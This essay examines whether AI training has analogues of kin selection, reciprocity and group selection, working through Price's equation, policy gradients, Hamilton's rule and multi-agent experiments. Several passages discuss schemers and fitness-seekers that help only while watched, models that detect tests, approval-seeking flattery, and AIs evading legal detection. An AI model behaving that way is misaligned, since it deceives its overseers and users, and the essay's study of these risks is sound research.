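# Whether AI training has counterparts to kin selection, reciprocity and group selection

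## The evolutionary explanations of altruism and how AI models are trained

In evolutionary biology, altruism is behaviour that disadvantages the animal performing it and benefits another. It occurs throughout the animal kingdom, and it puzzled Darwin because natural selection ought to favour animals that receive help without giving it. Biologists now explain it mainly by kin selection, reciprocity and group selection, and at least some human generosity fits the same explanations.

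Some writers have asked whether anything in AI training plays the role that kin selection, reciprocity and group selection played in the evolution of altruism in animals. Some infer from the differences between evolution and training that AI systems will lack kindness towards humans. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes this argument. Others reply that kindness may also have sources that evolution did not use, including the human writing that AI models learn from.

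### Altruism and kindness

Biologists write c for the cost to the helper and b for the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive fitness, meaning expected number of offspring. A vervet monkey that calls out when it sees a predator warns its neighbours but draws attention to itself, so c is its added risk and b is their benefit. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that found no food that night. Sterile workers in an ant colony leave no offspring and spend their lives tending the queen's. The animal need not intend to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the consequences for fitness determine whether an act is altruistic, and some of the most interesting cases come from insects, which presumably have no conscious intentions.

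Kindness is the motive of caring about another's welfare for its own sake. Philosophers make "for its own sake" precise by separating instrumental desires from ultimate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants to go to Main Street because they want an espresso and believe the best espresso is there. Their desire to go is instrumental, and it would vanish if the café closed. A shopkeeper who wants his customers to be happy so that they will come back also has an instrumental desire. An ultimate desire does not depend on another desire in this way. A nurse has one if she would want her patient to recover even if she never heard of him again.

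Biological altruism and kindness can each occur without the other. The worker ant is altruistic but, as far as anyone can tell, not kind. A mother who feeds the child she loves is kind, but her behaviour is usually not altruistic in the biological sense, because a surviving child adds to her own fitness.

Selection can nonetheless produce kindness. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument appears in the first of those encyclopedia entries, supposes that parents who look after their children well leave more descendants. Parents who really care will probably do this better than parents who only pretend to, so selection may well favour real care. Biologists call the reason selection favoured parental care, which is that it left more descendants, the ultimate explanation. The proximate explanation is the mechanism inside the parent that produces the care, such as affection or distress at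 the sound of crying. ("Ultimate" has a different meaning here from the one it has in "ultimate desire".) A parent's love, as a proximate mechanism, can be entirely sincere even though the ultimate explanation is only about numbers of offspring. The mechanism can also operate where the original reason for it is absent. For example, people adopt unrelated infants, which reduces their own reproduction and brings little prospect of repayment.

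Another distinction, relevant to systems that learn from reward, concerns how a desire for another's well-being arose. If an organism has the desire only because having it brought rewards, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz see a taint of egoism in its origin, but they still count it as a form of altruism, which they call "non-classical".

### Why selection seems to remove altruists

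The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who meet once. Each player either cooperates, which means paying c so that the other receives b, or defects, which means doing nothing. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the payoffs in general form: b − c to each of two cooperators, −c to a cooperator who meets a defector, b to a defector who meets a cooperator, and 0 to each of two defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player receives:

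| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Either way, the defector gains 1 by avoiding the cost of cooperating. Yet two cooperators get 2 each, while two defectors get nothing. Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

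Now suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs, that offspring behave as their parents did, and that payoffs determine numbers of offspring. If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's average payoff is 3p − 1 and a defector's is 3p. When nine in ten cooperate, those payoffs are 1.7 and 2.7; when one in ten does, they are −0.7 and 0.3. Defectors always get 1 more, so their share grows in every generation until no cooperators remain. Selection favours the type with the higher payoff at every step, yet the population's average payoff, 2p, falls from nearly 2, if almost everyone cooperates at first, to 0.

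Cooperators do worse than defectors because pairing is random. If cooperators met only each other, they would earn 2 each while defectors, paired with other defectors, earned 0, and cooperation would spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the general lesson that altruism can evolve only if the recipients of help are altruists more often than chance would predict. Family ties are the most important source of this correlation in nature, but the arithmetic is the same for any source.

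Biologists have proposed several solutions to the dilemma, each with its own condition on b and c. Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are more likely than random members of the population to carry the same genes for helping. Direct reciprocity favours help between individuals who meet repeatedly, because the recipient can return the help later. Indirect reciprocity favours help that others see or hear about, because a reputation for helping brings help from third parties. Partner choice favours helpful individuals, because others seek them out as partners and abandon unhelpful ones. Group selection favours cooperation, because groups with many cooperators outgrow or outlast groups with few, even though defectors do better than cooperators within each group.

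A bat that shares blood and later receives some back has lost nothing over its lifetime, so reciprocity explains altruism only if we count what the helper loses at the moment of helping. Biologists know this but still use the name "reciprocal altruism". Some behaviour that benefits others was never a puzzle, because an animal that refrained from it would be worse off. For example, an animal that joins a herd lowers its own risk of being eaten and, incidentally, the risk to the others.

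### How developers make a model

The AI systems in this debate are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. Each is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion of them. Engineers design the sequence of operations, and training sets the weights, which start out more or less random.

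Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a large body of mostly human-written text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A number called the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In gradient descent, the program calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights were slightly larger, then shifts all the weights a little in the directions that reduce the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. A network that gets good at predicting letters of condolence or quarrels between friends has learned a good deal about how people treat one another, but it may not have acquired any of their motives. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It,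 points out that one can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, which does not ensure that it answers questions well, so developers follow pretraining with preference training. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Sometimes another language model, following written guidelines, replaces the human judges.

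Reinforcement learning on tasks replaces the judges with a check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a program awards 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. The usual training rules, called policy gradient methods, make an action more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeded the average. If one of four attempts at a problem succeeds, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt scored 0.75 above the average, so the update makes it more likely with a weight of 0.75. Each failed attempt scored 0.25 below the average and becomes less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Much preference training uses the same rule, with the reward model's score in place of the check.

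In multi-agent reinforcement learning, developers train several agents in one environment where each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the table above, each rewarded with its own payoff and each cooperating half the time at first. Cooperating earns an agent 0.5 on average and defecting earns 1.5, so the policy gradient makes defection more likely. The same holds at any other rate of cooperation, because defecting always earns 1 more. Both agents move towards mutual defection and a reward of zero, as the population of animals did under selection.

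This kind of training is less settled than the other stages of building language models, and much of the research on it has used small agents in simulated games. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observed that developers were building and testing their systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact.

### Where training departs from natural selection

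People compare gradient descent to natural selection because both adjust a system's internals according to its behavior, and neither involves understanding the mechanisms that result. They differ in what they adjust, how success is passed on, and where the standard of success comes from.

Natural selection works on a population. Individuals vary, and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent ordinarily changes one set of weights again and again. The closest thing it has to a population is the batch of attempts a model makes at a problem, but the same network produces all of them. Natural selection also shapes the brain only through the genome, which in humans holds about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the human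 genome. Based on this difference, *If Anyone Builds It* conjectures that building a real friend may have been the simplest way for genes to build something that looked like one, whereas a network has room for many friendly-sounding patterns with no friendship behind them.

Models do not reproduce during training; each update changes a model's weights based on how it did on a batch of problems. Fitness therefore has no literal meaning there, and the benefit b and cost c need a new unit, most naturally reward. Measured in reward, some behavior that looks like sacrifice no longer counts as one. An assistant that works through a tedious request for a stranger bears a cost only if refusing, or doing the job badly, would have earned it more reward.

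Finally, people choose the reward in AI training, whereas nobody decided that vervet monkeys should be rewarded for offspring and not for alarm calls. Developers decide which text to pretrain on, what instructions to give the judges and which tests the code must pass. If they want a model to help others even when this lowers its score on some task, they can add a reward for doing so. But they directly choose only which outputs score well, and different internal processes can produce the same outputs. A comforting reply to a grieving user earns the same rating whether or not anything in the model amounts to concern for that user.

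Something closer to natural selection happens outside training. Companies release many models, customers adopt some and ignore others, and developers copy the designs that succeed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among corporations and militaries will make this process favour selfish systems, because an AI that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. He illustrates this with a scenario he labels hypothetical and speculative. His argument concerns which finished models people copy and deploy, so it would apply even if one developer's training had produced exactly the altruistic system the developer wanted.

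## What would count as an analogue of an evolutionary mechanism

A counterpart to kin selection or reciprocity could resemble the original in the pressure that favoured helping, in the motive that the pressure produced, or in both. The pressure is part of a trait's ultimate explanation and the motive is part of its proximate explanation, a distinction that Ernst Mayr made standard in 1961. A father who gets up at night for a crying child does so out of love, whether or not he knows about genes.

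In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen listed four questions to ask about any behaviour: what triggers it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps survival, and how it evolved. The first two concern proximate causes and the last two concern ultimate causes. For a neural network, the ultimate question is why training reinforced a behaviour, and the proximate question is which computations now produce it. A feature of training might closely match kin selection in what it reinforces without giving the model anything like a father's love for his child.

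### Empathy as a test case

*Human Values Are Contingent*, the supplement from If Anyone Builds It, offers a guess about how human empathy arose. Our ancestors lived among allies and rivals, and those who could predict who was about to betray them did better. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had a brain much like the others. So they evolved a way to use their own brains to model another person's beliefs and preferences. Evolution did not keep this process separate from the predictor's own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Selection may later have reused the same machinery to give people a concept of themselves.

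On this account, the selection pressure was for prediction, and fellow feeling was a by-product of using one's own brain to predict others. The supplement argues that gradient descent cannot take this shortcut because a network does not start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes or pain signals, so it must learn from scratch to model something unlike itself. Even evolution might have solved the problem differently. The supplement describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and who cooperate by calculating that one individual shares 50 percent of their genes and another 12.5 percent. Such aliens might never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to strangers.

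Pretraining is a good test case because it also rewards predicting people. If the guess about empathy is right, a similar pressure on different starting machinery can produce prediction without sympathy. The argument is strongest for the start of pretraining, when the weights are nearly random. By the time preference training begins, the network has already learned a great deal about people, and it writes its own replies with the same weights it used to predict theirs. Its model of humans may therefore overlap with whatever produces its own behavior, though for a different reason than in primates. Overlap alone would not be sympathy, since a con artist also predicts other people's distress well. It is still unknown whether a model's representation of a person's distress affects its behavior when its reward does not depend on that person.

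### How far the mathematics agrees

The likeness between selection and reinforcement is much closer in their equations. The geneticist George Price wrote the change in a population's average trait as a sum of two terms:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is relative fitness (an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average), and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. *Price's equation made clear* identifies the covariance with selection and the other term with transmission, which matters whenever offspring differ systematically from their parents. To analyse group selection, biologists divide the covariance into a part within groups and a part between groups.

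Suppose 20 animals in a population of 100 are helpers, and for some reason helpers leave 1 offspring each while the others leave 0.5 on average. The next generation has 20 offspring of helpers and 40 of non-helpers, so the helpers' share rises from 20% to 33%. With z = 1 for a helper and z = 0 for any other animal, the covariance is 0.133, which equals this rise. If one in ten of the helpers' offspring did not help, the transmission term would be −0.033 and the share would rise only to 30%.

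Now give the same numbers to a single learning agent. It can finish its own task for a reward of 0.5, or it can stop to help another agent, for which the developer pays it 1. At first it helps 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.6. The network computes a number called a logit for each action, and an action's probability rises with its logit. The policy gradient is also a covariance:

policy gradient = Cov(reward, gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

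Reward replaces fitness, and the gradient of the log-probability replaces the trait. If an agent helps with probability 0.2, the gradient with respect to the logit of helping is 0.8 when it helps and −0.2 when it does not. This gradient averages zero, so its covariance with reward is the mean of their product. With a reward of 1 for helping and 0.5 for not helping, the covariance is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08.

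The replicator equation, the standard description of selection in continuous time, gives the same figure. A type's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the amount by which the type's payoff exceeds the average, here 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. The step from populations to learners is to treat a type's share of the population as the probability that one agent takes an action, a correspondence that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes from earlier work.

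However, the replicator's 0.08 is the growth in the share of helpers, while the policy gradient's 0.08 is the growth in a logit. Converted back into probabilities, ordinary policy gradient raises the probability of helping at a rate of only 0.0256. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difference to an extra factor in the update, the action's own probability. A variant, the natural policy gradient, corrects for how far a change in the logits moves the probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that this variant yields the replicator equation exactly for a simple choice among fixed options.

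| Growth in the probability of helping | Agent helps 20% of the time | Agent helps 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, natural policy gradient | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.0256 | 0.0001 |

At 20% the ordinary rule is about three times slower than selection, and at 1% it is about fifty times slower. Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the effect in matching pennies, a game that one player wins when both show the same face of a coin. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. A learner using ordinary policy gradient was slow to switch. Its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew with the length of the game, and grew faster when the researchers added a third action that always lost. An algorithm closely related to the replicator equation kept its shortfall nearly constant in both versions. By the same logic, an agent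 that has almost stopped helping will be slow to start again when helping begins to pay off.

Economists established the link between learning and selection before policy gradients were in wide use. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a learning model that psychologists had developed in the 1950s. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the model's update rule in its simplest form. After an action with payoff u, between 0 and 1, the agent raises that action's probability p by αu(1 − p), where α is a small step size, and lowers the other actions' probabilities to compensate. With α = 0.1, our agent's probability of helping rises by 0.08 after it helps and falls by 0.01 after it works on its own task. The agent helps a fifth of the time, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008,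 which is one tenth of the 0.08 given by the replicator equation. As α shrinks towards zero, the agent's path follows the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. Börgers and Sarin also found conditions under which the match is imperfect, because the learner drifts towards probability matching, where it spreads its choices across options instead of settling on the best one.

The agreement holds only as the step size goes to zero, and real training takes steps of finite size. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos) shows that a model of natural selection, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm all have the replicator equation as their limit, yet can behave very differently in discrete steps, even in games with two players and two actions.

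Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes the comparison furthest. He rearranges Price's equation so that natural selection, Bayesian updating and the usual ways of training neural networks all become special cases. When the variation in a population shrinks towards zero, the regression of fitness on the trait becomes the slope of performance at a single point, which is the quantity gradient descent uses. Frank says explicitly that this is a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis. Price's equation is an identity, true of any collection whose average changes, including the stones on a beach when waves carry off the small ones. So being able to write training in this form is no evidence that it produces what evolution produced. The equation is still useful for finding counterparts, because it directs us to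 whatever makes helping covary with reward.

### What the equations leave out

Biologists explain altruism by asking who loses fitness by helping and who carries the genes for helping. Those questions have no obvious answer when a single network produces both the helping and the refusing. The same weights also produce behavior in many situations, so reinforcing help in one can change behavior in others where the agent received no reward. The covariance of reward and action on the training tasks does not include those changes.

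Pretraining departs further from selection because it copies examples regardless of their payoff. For a simple choice, the pretraining update to an action's logit is proportional to the action's frequency in the text minus the probability the network currently gives it. If people help in 20% of scenes of some kind, the update reaches zero when the network predicts help 20% of the time, however the helpers fared. In our example, reward would instead push the agent towards helping every time.

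Barzdukas and colleagues ran an experiment in which selection follows copying. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate a mixture of transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B. Bob did the reverse, and the questions under the two labels were identical. After this stage the model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model gave. The model came to speak almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although it was still able to answer those questions.

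In another run, 80% of the transcripts came from a character that answered questions dated up to 2024, and the rest from characters with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. After imitation training, the model closely reproduced this mixture, choosing the 2024 character 78% of the time. Reinforcement on questions dated 2025 moved it mostly to the 2025 character, and reinforcement on questions dated 2026 moved it to the 2026 character. It never answered questions dated 2027. The researchers planted and labelled these characters in a set-up they call deliberately artificial, so the result shows only that reward can work this way. If a model acquired several dispositions towards people from human text, reward might likewise select among them without creating new ones.

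### The four tests

We can judge a proposed analogue with four questions about the feature of training in question.

1. *Does training reinforce costly help?* The cost is what the agent gives up at the moment of acting, measured in reward. The agent in the example gives up 0.5. If the developer stopped paying for help, its probability of helping would fall at first as fast as it had been rising, by 0.08 per unit of time instead of growing by 0.08. Something in training has to make up for the cost, and a comparison with evolution should say what that is.
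2. *Does it instil a motive or only conduct?* Kindness is a motive, and a model could help reliably without it.
3. *Are humans among the beneficiaries?* Evolutionary mechanisms favour help towards particular individuals, such as relatives, partners or members of the group. A training method could reproduce one of them perfectly and leave an AI system generous only to other AI systems.
4. *Does the disposition last when the pressure ends?* People adopt unrelated infants although adoption does nothing for their genes. The corresponding condition for a model is that rewards stop while its weights stay fixed, as they usually do for a model in use. If training goes on and starts to reward refusal, it will wear away a kind motive along with a mercenary one.

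The answers can come apart, and two awkward cases show how.

### An agent that helps because help pays

Rewarded help can still count as altruism, because every mechanism that biologists use to explain altruism offsets the helper's loss somewhere, through surviving relatives, returned favours or successful groups. Otherwise selection would have removed the trait. The paid agent therefore passes the cost test, since it gives up 0.5 when it stops work, even though the developer's reward of 1 more than makes up the loss. Whether its motive is kind depends on the role of the reward. If the reward only explains how the disposition to help came about, it plays the same part as surviving children do in explaining a father's love. If the agent helps in order to get the reward, it is like a shopkeeper, whom nobody calls altruistic for serving customers.

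Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to try to infer what an AI wants from what its training rewards. They use it to consider which of the "cognitive patterns" that drive an AI's behaviour would act during training in ways that lead to their own selection. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, restates the idea and lists three prominent answers. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers have some other long-term goal and want influence after training to serve it. Kludges pursue a patchwork of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user.

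The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge would all behave the same way in training, under the model's assumption that each has found the behaviour that training favours most. In our example, they all help. After training, the fitness-seeker stops helping once it is sure that nobody is scoring it, and the schemer stops once helping no longer serves its plan. The kludge keeps helping in situations that resemble those where helping was rewarded.

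The same training record would also fit a model that cares about the recipient, as long as reward follows the recipient's welfare. Elliott Sober's argument that selection may favour real parental care over pretence relies on a measure of success that is hard to fake, because a neglected child may die even if it was fond of its parents. A person comparing two chatbot answers is easier to fool and may prefer the flattering one. Where approval and welfare conflict, a model that seeks approval gets more reward than one that seeks the person's welfare, so training will favour the first.

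Where they do not conflict, the two motives earn the same reward, so we cannot tell from the rewards alone which one the model has. Selection and ordinary policy gradient affect such a tie differently. Suppose that care drives a model's conduct 30% of the time and a wish for approval 10% of the time, that both earn the highest reward, and that various worse dispositions account for the remaining 60%. Under the replicator equation, the worse dispositions become rarer and care stays three times as common as the wish for approval. Under ordinary policy gradient, the logit for care at first grows three times as fast as the logit for the wish for approval, so the ratio between them widens. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the more common of any two dispositions tied for the highest reward gains on the other in this way, provided that training changes only how often each one acts. They leave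 open whether the less common one eventually disappears. If real models behave at all like this, then which motive survives depends heavily on which one pretraining made more common, whether that motive is good or bad.

The follow-up post itself warns against relying on the behavioural selection model alone. The model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own aims, which the post says might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also leaves out culture, which the post says accounts for a huge part of human motivation and which may come to shape AI systems too as they gain memory and communicate more with one another.

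### An agent that helps when nothing is at stake

A model that patiently explains a joke to a user fails the cost test if a curt reply would have received the same reward, because the model gives up nothing by helping. Its help is no more of an evolutionary puzzle than the safety an animal gives its neighbours by joining a herd. If this happened during training, the policy gradient would leave the probability of helping unchanged, because both replies receive the same reward. The patience must have come from the human text the model learned from or from habits it acquired where patience was rewarded.

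Unrewarded help is better evidence of motive than rewarded help, because a reward can't explain it. But it counts as evidence only if the agent can tell that it has nothing to gain or lose. An agent that can't distinguish a conversation from those in training may be helping out of habit. If it suspects a hidden test, it has a reason to help, and Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that the most capable models can tell artificial tests from real use.

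Help that requires no sacrifice also doesn't show how much the agent would give up. An experimenter could find out by fixing the weights, truthfully assuring the agent that no reward depends on its choice, and increasing the sacrifice in steps while varying how badly the recipient needs help. A fitness-seeker that believed the assurance would have no reason to help, however small the sacrifice. A kludge would respond to how closely the situation resembled its training. An agent that cared about the recipient should accept larger sacrifices when the need was greater. A schemer that doubted the assurance could imitate the caring agent, and it is hard to see how an experimenter could prove to a model that nobody is watching.

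## Kin selection, shared rewards and shared parameters

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an animal that helps its relatives at its own expense. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here b and c are the benefit and cost of helping, and r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, meaning how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same gene. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, half-siblings 1/4 and first cousins 1/8. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) gives the example of a lioness who could feed her sister's starving cub. Her sister would gain one surviving offspring, so b is 1. If the lost food lowers the chance that the lioness's own healthy cub survives by a quarter, c is 1/4. Since rb is 1/2, which is greater than c, selection favours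 feeding the cub.

### Why the rule holds

Suppose that a share p of a population carries a gene for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and that each animal plays with a relative instead of a random partner. With probability r the two have the same version of the gene because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Otherwise the partner is like any other member of the population. A cooperator therefore meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)p. Their average payoffs are:

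cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

defector: b(1 − r)p

Cooperators get rb − c more than defectors do, however common cooperators are. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators who play with full siblings get 0.5 more. With half-siblings they get 0.25 less, and with random partners 1 less.

This calculation adds up the help that an animal receives, but Hamilton also showed how to add up the help that it gives. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) explains his concept of inclusive fitness, which multiplies the recipient's gain b by relatedness r and subtracts the animal's own loss c. Each additional offspring of a relative therefore counts as r of the animal's own.

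In biology the two calculations give the same result, but in AI training they suggest different analogues. Running several agents on the same weights seems to copy the first, because partners then behave alike, but it often fails to produce cooperation. A developer can copy the second by adding part of one agent's reward to another's.

### Relatedness as a reward weight

Suppose that two agents with separate networks play the prisoner's dilemma once, cooperating with probabilities p1 and p2. On average, agent 1 earns

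b·p2 − c·p1

Agent 1 controls only p1, so the gradient of its reward with respect to its own behavior is −c, and it learns to defect. The same thing often happens in longer games. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that agents learning independently from their own returns often end up in mutual defection unless someone changes the rewards or incentives.

Now suppose the developer adds r times agent 2's reward to agent 1's:

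(b·p2 − c·p1) + r(b·p1 − c·p2)

The gradient with respect to p1 becomes rb − c, so agent 1 learns to cooperate exactly when Hamilton's rule is satisfied. With b = 3 and c = 1, it needs r above 1/3. At r = 1/2 the gradient is 0.5, the same as the advantage of cooperators who play with full siblings. (A network adjusts logits instead of probabilities, which multiplies each gradient by p1(1 − p1). That changes the speed of learning but not its direction.)

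A team reward gives every agent the sum of the group's rewards, which sets r to 1. The gradient is then b − c, or 2 in this example, and agents learn to help whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. If the developer gives each agent the average instead of the sum, the gradient halves but stays positive.

Relatedness between animals depends on their ancestry, whereas a developer can set a reward weight to any number. Butler and Egerstedt set it to the importance of the other agent's task divided by the importance of the agent's own, so it can exceed 1, which genetic relatedness can't. In one of their simulations, two agents have to swap places. When the blue agent's task is less important, it backs away from its own goal until the red agent can get around it.

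The weights can also differ between pairs. Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, arrange them in a table with a row and a column for each robot. If every robot gives weight only to itself, the game is an ordinary selfish one. If all the weights are 1, the robots form a single team. Blocks of ones produce separate coalitions that cooperate internally but not with each other.

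### Why sharing parameters is not enough

Developers often run all the agents in a game on one set of weights to speed up training. The agents are then like clones, which have a relatedness of 1. If the network cooperates with probability p, both copies do, and each earns (b − c)p on average. With b = 3 and c = 1 that is 2p, which is highest when both always cooperate. Training may not find this policy by itself.

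Sharing parameters usually doesn't lead copies to cooperate, because the standard update makes each copy's action more or less likely according to that copy's own reward. The partner uses the same weights, but its action is a separate random draw, so it is equally likely to cooperate whichever action the copy takes. Defecting therefore still earns a copy 1 more, as it does with separate networks. The gradient on the shared logit is −c·p(1 − p) per copy, where p is the probability of cooperating and c = 1 is the reward a copy gives up by cooperating. At p = 0.5 this is −0.25. Training continues until both copies always defect and earn nothing.

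The update omits the effect of changing the weights on the partner's behavior. A developer can include this effect by crediting each action with both copies' rewards, or by differentiating (b − c)p directly. At p = 0.5, raising the shared logit changes copy 1's expected reward at a rate of −0.25 through its own action and +0.75 through copy 2's. The total is +0.5, or (b − c)p(1 − p), so the network learns to cooperate.

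| Arrangement | Gradient on the probability of cooperating | With b = 3, c = 1 | Agents learn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, own reward only | −c | −1 | defect |
| Separate networks, plus half the partner's reward | rb − c | 0.5 | cooperate |
| Separate networks, team reward | b − c | 2 | cooperate |
| Shared weights, each copy credited with its own reward | −c | −1 | defect |
| Shared weights, effects on both copies counted | b − c | 2 | cooperate |

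Researchers have deliberately chosen between these updates. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) uses one network for all the players in a game and constructs an update that counts only the effect of each player's own strategy on its own payoff. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) instead trains an agent as if the opponent's policy mirrored its own, to encourage the agent to cooperate with itself. It proves that in symmetric games this is equivalent to self-play with reward sharing. The mirrored update has no effect in a zero-sum game, because whatever one copy gains the other loses.

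Experiments mostly agree with the calculation. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built nine games that pit individual against collective interests. Agents that shared weights but received individual rewards mostly learned to play selfishly, and often earned less than agents that shared both weights and rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could respond to the previous round. Even so, policy-gradient training reliably produced cooperation only when cooperating was each player's best choice whatever the other did, which means the game was no longer a dilemma.

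Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a result that the one-shot calculation does not predict. They placed 900 agents on a grid, all using one network, and had each repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Although each agent was rewarded only with its own average payoff, cooperation stayed high when the agents tried few random actions during training. It collapsed when they tried more or when defection became more tempting.

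One likely reason is that the agents repeatedly met the same neighbours, could see what they had last done, and gave future rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. An agent that defected could therefore lose its neighbours' later cooperation. Cooperators also gave up little in these games, where c ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 and b was always c + 1.

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse partly to the shared network, because cooperation partly recovered at high exploration when they divided the agents at random among ten networks. However, the ten-network population cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee put the point of collapse at 55% cooperation for one network and 15% for ten. The trends differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that separate networks would make agents more cooperative.

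### Artificial genes

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) modeled relatedness more biologically in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and the similarity of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. For example, agents with genes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 3/4. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by their similarity.

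The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each. Each agent was a Q-learner, which estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It could identify its opponent but couldn't see the opponent's genes or remember its past moves. The agents all played prisoner's dilemmas with one another. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts if similarity stands in for r. Without the added reward, they all defected. The results were the same whether the agents started as all cooperators, all defectors or a mixture.

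With b = 3 and c = 1, such an agent should help any opponent that matches it on at least three of its six genes, which is 41 of the other 63 agents. Kin selection would favor helping far fewer. Two random strings match at half their positions on average, so a typical stranger has a similarity of 1/2. In biology its relatedness would be zero, because r counts only similarity beyond what chance would produce. The experiment therefore confirms that Q-learners follow the weights in their rewards, but selection would not have produced those weights.

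In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each used a single strategy for everyone. The researchers linked the agents into a network of eight communities, each made up of eight agents with identical genes. Cooperation was more common when more of the links stayed within communities and when b was larger relative to c. Similarly, animals that stay near their birthplace can benefit their kin without recognising them, because their neighbours are mostly relatives. Some cooperation also appeared without the added reward, so the network structure may also have encouraged cooperation by itself.

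### Kin selection without a reward

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation without reward or learning. It started with 2,000 agents on a grid with edible plants. Each agent had its own small neural network, whose weights stayed fixed for life. Agents lost energy over time, regained it by eating, and died when it ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce an offspring, which received a copy of its parent's weights with small random changes. An agent could also feed a neighbour by transferring one plant's worth of energy to it, and got nothing in return.

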